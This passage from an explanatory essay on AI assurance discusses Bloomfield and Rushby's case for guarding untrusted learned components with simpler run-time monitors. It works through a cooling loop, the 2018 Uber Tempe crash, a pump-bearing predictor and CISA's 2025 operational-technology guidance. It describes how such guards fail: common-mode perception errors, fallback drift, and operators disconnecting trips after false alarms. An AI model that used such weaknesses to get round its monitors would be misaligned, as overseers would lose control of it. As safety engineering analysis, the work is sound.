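In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) generalize this engineering practice, arguing that assurance should rest on surrounding components that people understand, with little or no reliance on the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, describe this as a choice between "safe use of AI" and "safe AI".

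Bloomfield and Rushby argue that testing is not enough for a critical system, and that engineers also have to know how it works, how it fails and why it has the properties they need. Engineers can know this about conventional software but not about a learned component, so they should treat that component as an untrusted black box and have something else check or guard it at run time. Bloomfield and Rushby think that trying to make the AI itself trustworthy is intrinsically difficult and usually gives little credible assurance.

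Nuclear plants use several safeguards in sequence. The ordinary control system holds the reactor at its target, a limitation system reduces power if the reactor moves too far from it, and a separate system shuts the reactor down if that fails. The opaque program, the standby cooler and the trip now give the cooling loop the same three layers.

The argument works well for the cooling loop because a sensor can measure the danger directly, but it is harder to apply to a self-driving car. A guard that brakes for pedestrians has to recognise them, and the car uses a neural network because nobody can write simple rules for that. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that it is difficult to provide perception without AI, so the guard may need AI as well. They ask for a guard that differs from the main system and is demonstrably more reliable. But two networks can fail on the same difficult scene, and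 if engineers could demonstrate that a network perceives reliably enough to be the guard, the case for treating the main network as untrusted would be weaker.

Bloomfield and Rushby discuss an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board, the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The software classified her first as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movements, so it could not predict that she would cross the car's path. It recognised the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, but then held back braking for one second because its designers wanted to avoid false alarms.

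At about 43 mph, or 19.2 m/s, a car that brakes at 7 m/s² needs 26 m to stop:

19.2² / (2 × 7) = 26 m

It covers that distance in 1.4 seconds at full speed. So by the time the software recognised the danger, it was probably already too late for braking alone to prevent the collision, even without the one-second delay.

A simpler rule, to slow down for any object that might enter the lane, might have helped without identifying the pedestrian. The radar had detected something ahead, and the car would not have had to classify it as a "vehicle" or a "bicycle" before slowing. Such a rule would also cause more false alarms. The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking, but Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

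The same approach works for the network that predicts bearing failure from the sound of a pump. A failing bearing usually gets hot, so a temperature sensor on it could stop the pump before it seizes, though perhaps only hours before, and the owner wanted a month's warning. After a missed prediction, the owner would have to replace only the bearing instead of the whole pump, although the sensor would not make the network's predictions more accurate.

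Bloomfield and Rushby's advice is therefore sound wherever a guard can measure the danger, or an early consequence of it, more simply than the AI does its job. Where no guard can do this, engineers still need evidence about the network itself. The advice is hardest to follow for general-purpose language models that write code or do research because, as they concede, correct results are not easy to define or check.

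### Government guidance for industrial plants

Operational technology is the hardware and software that controls physical equipment, from water works to factory lines. On 3 December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies in the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain published guidance on using AI in these systems, titled *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*.

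The American Hospital Association (AHA, 2025) summarises the guidance's four principles for its members. Owners should understand the particular risks of AI in these settings; assess whether there is a business case for it and manage the security of the plant's data; set up governance and assurance; and build safety and security practices into the systems. The AHA thinks hospitals can apply this guidance to energy control, ventilation and life-safety systems.

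Under the second principle, which is easy to overlook, a learned program in the cooling loop must save enough energy, or do enough that the heat balance cannot, to justify the monitor, the standby cooler and their maintenance.

CISA names two risks that apply directly to run-time monitors. Models of the plant can drift over time, and safety processes can be bypassed. Drift can affect the fallback as well as the AI. Suppose scale builds up in the standby cooler until it can remove only 1.8 MW. If it takes over at 37.8 °C while the machine still gives off 2.0 MW, the water keeps warming by about 1 K every 105 seconds and reaches the 40 °C trip in about four minutes. This can happen without anyone changing a setting, and the only way to detect the lost capacity in advance is to run the standby cooler at full load from time to time.

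Bypasses usually start with false alarms. If the trip stops the machine needlessly every week, somebody will eventually disconnect it to get through a shift. The safety case allows the trip to fail once in 200 demands. Disconnecting the trip for 44 hours a year uses up that allowance, even if it never fails while connected.
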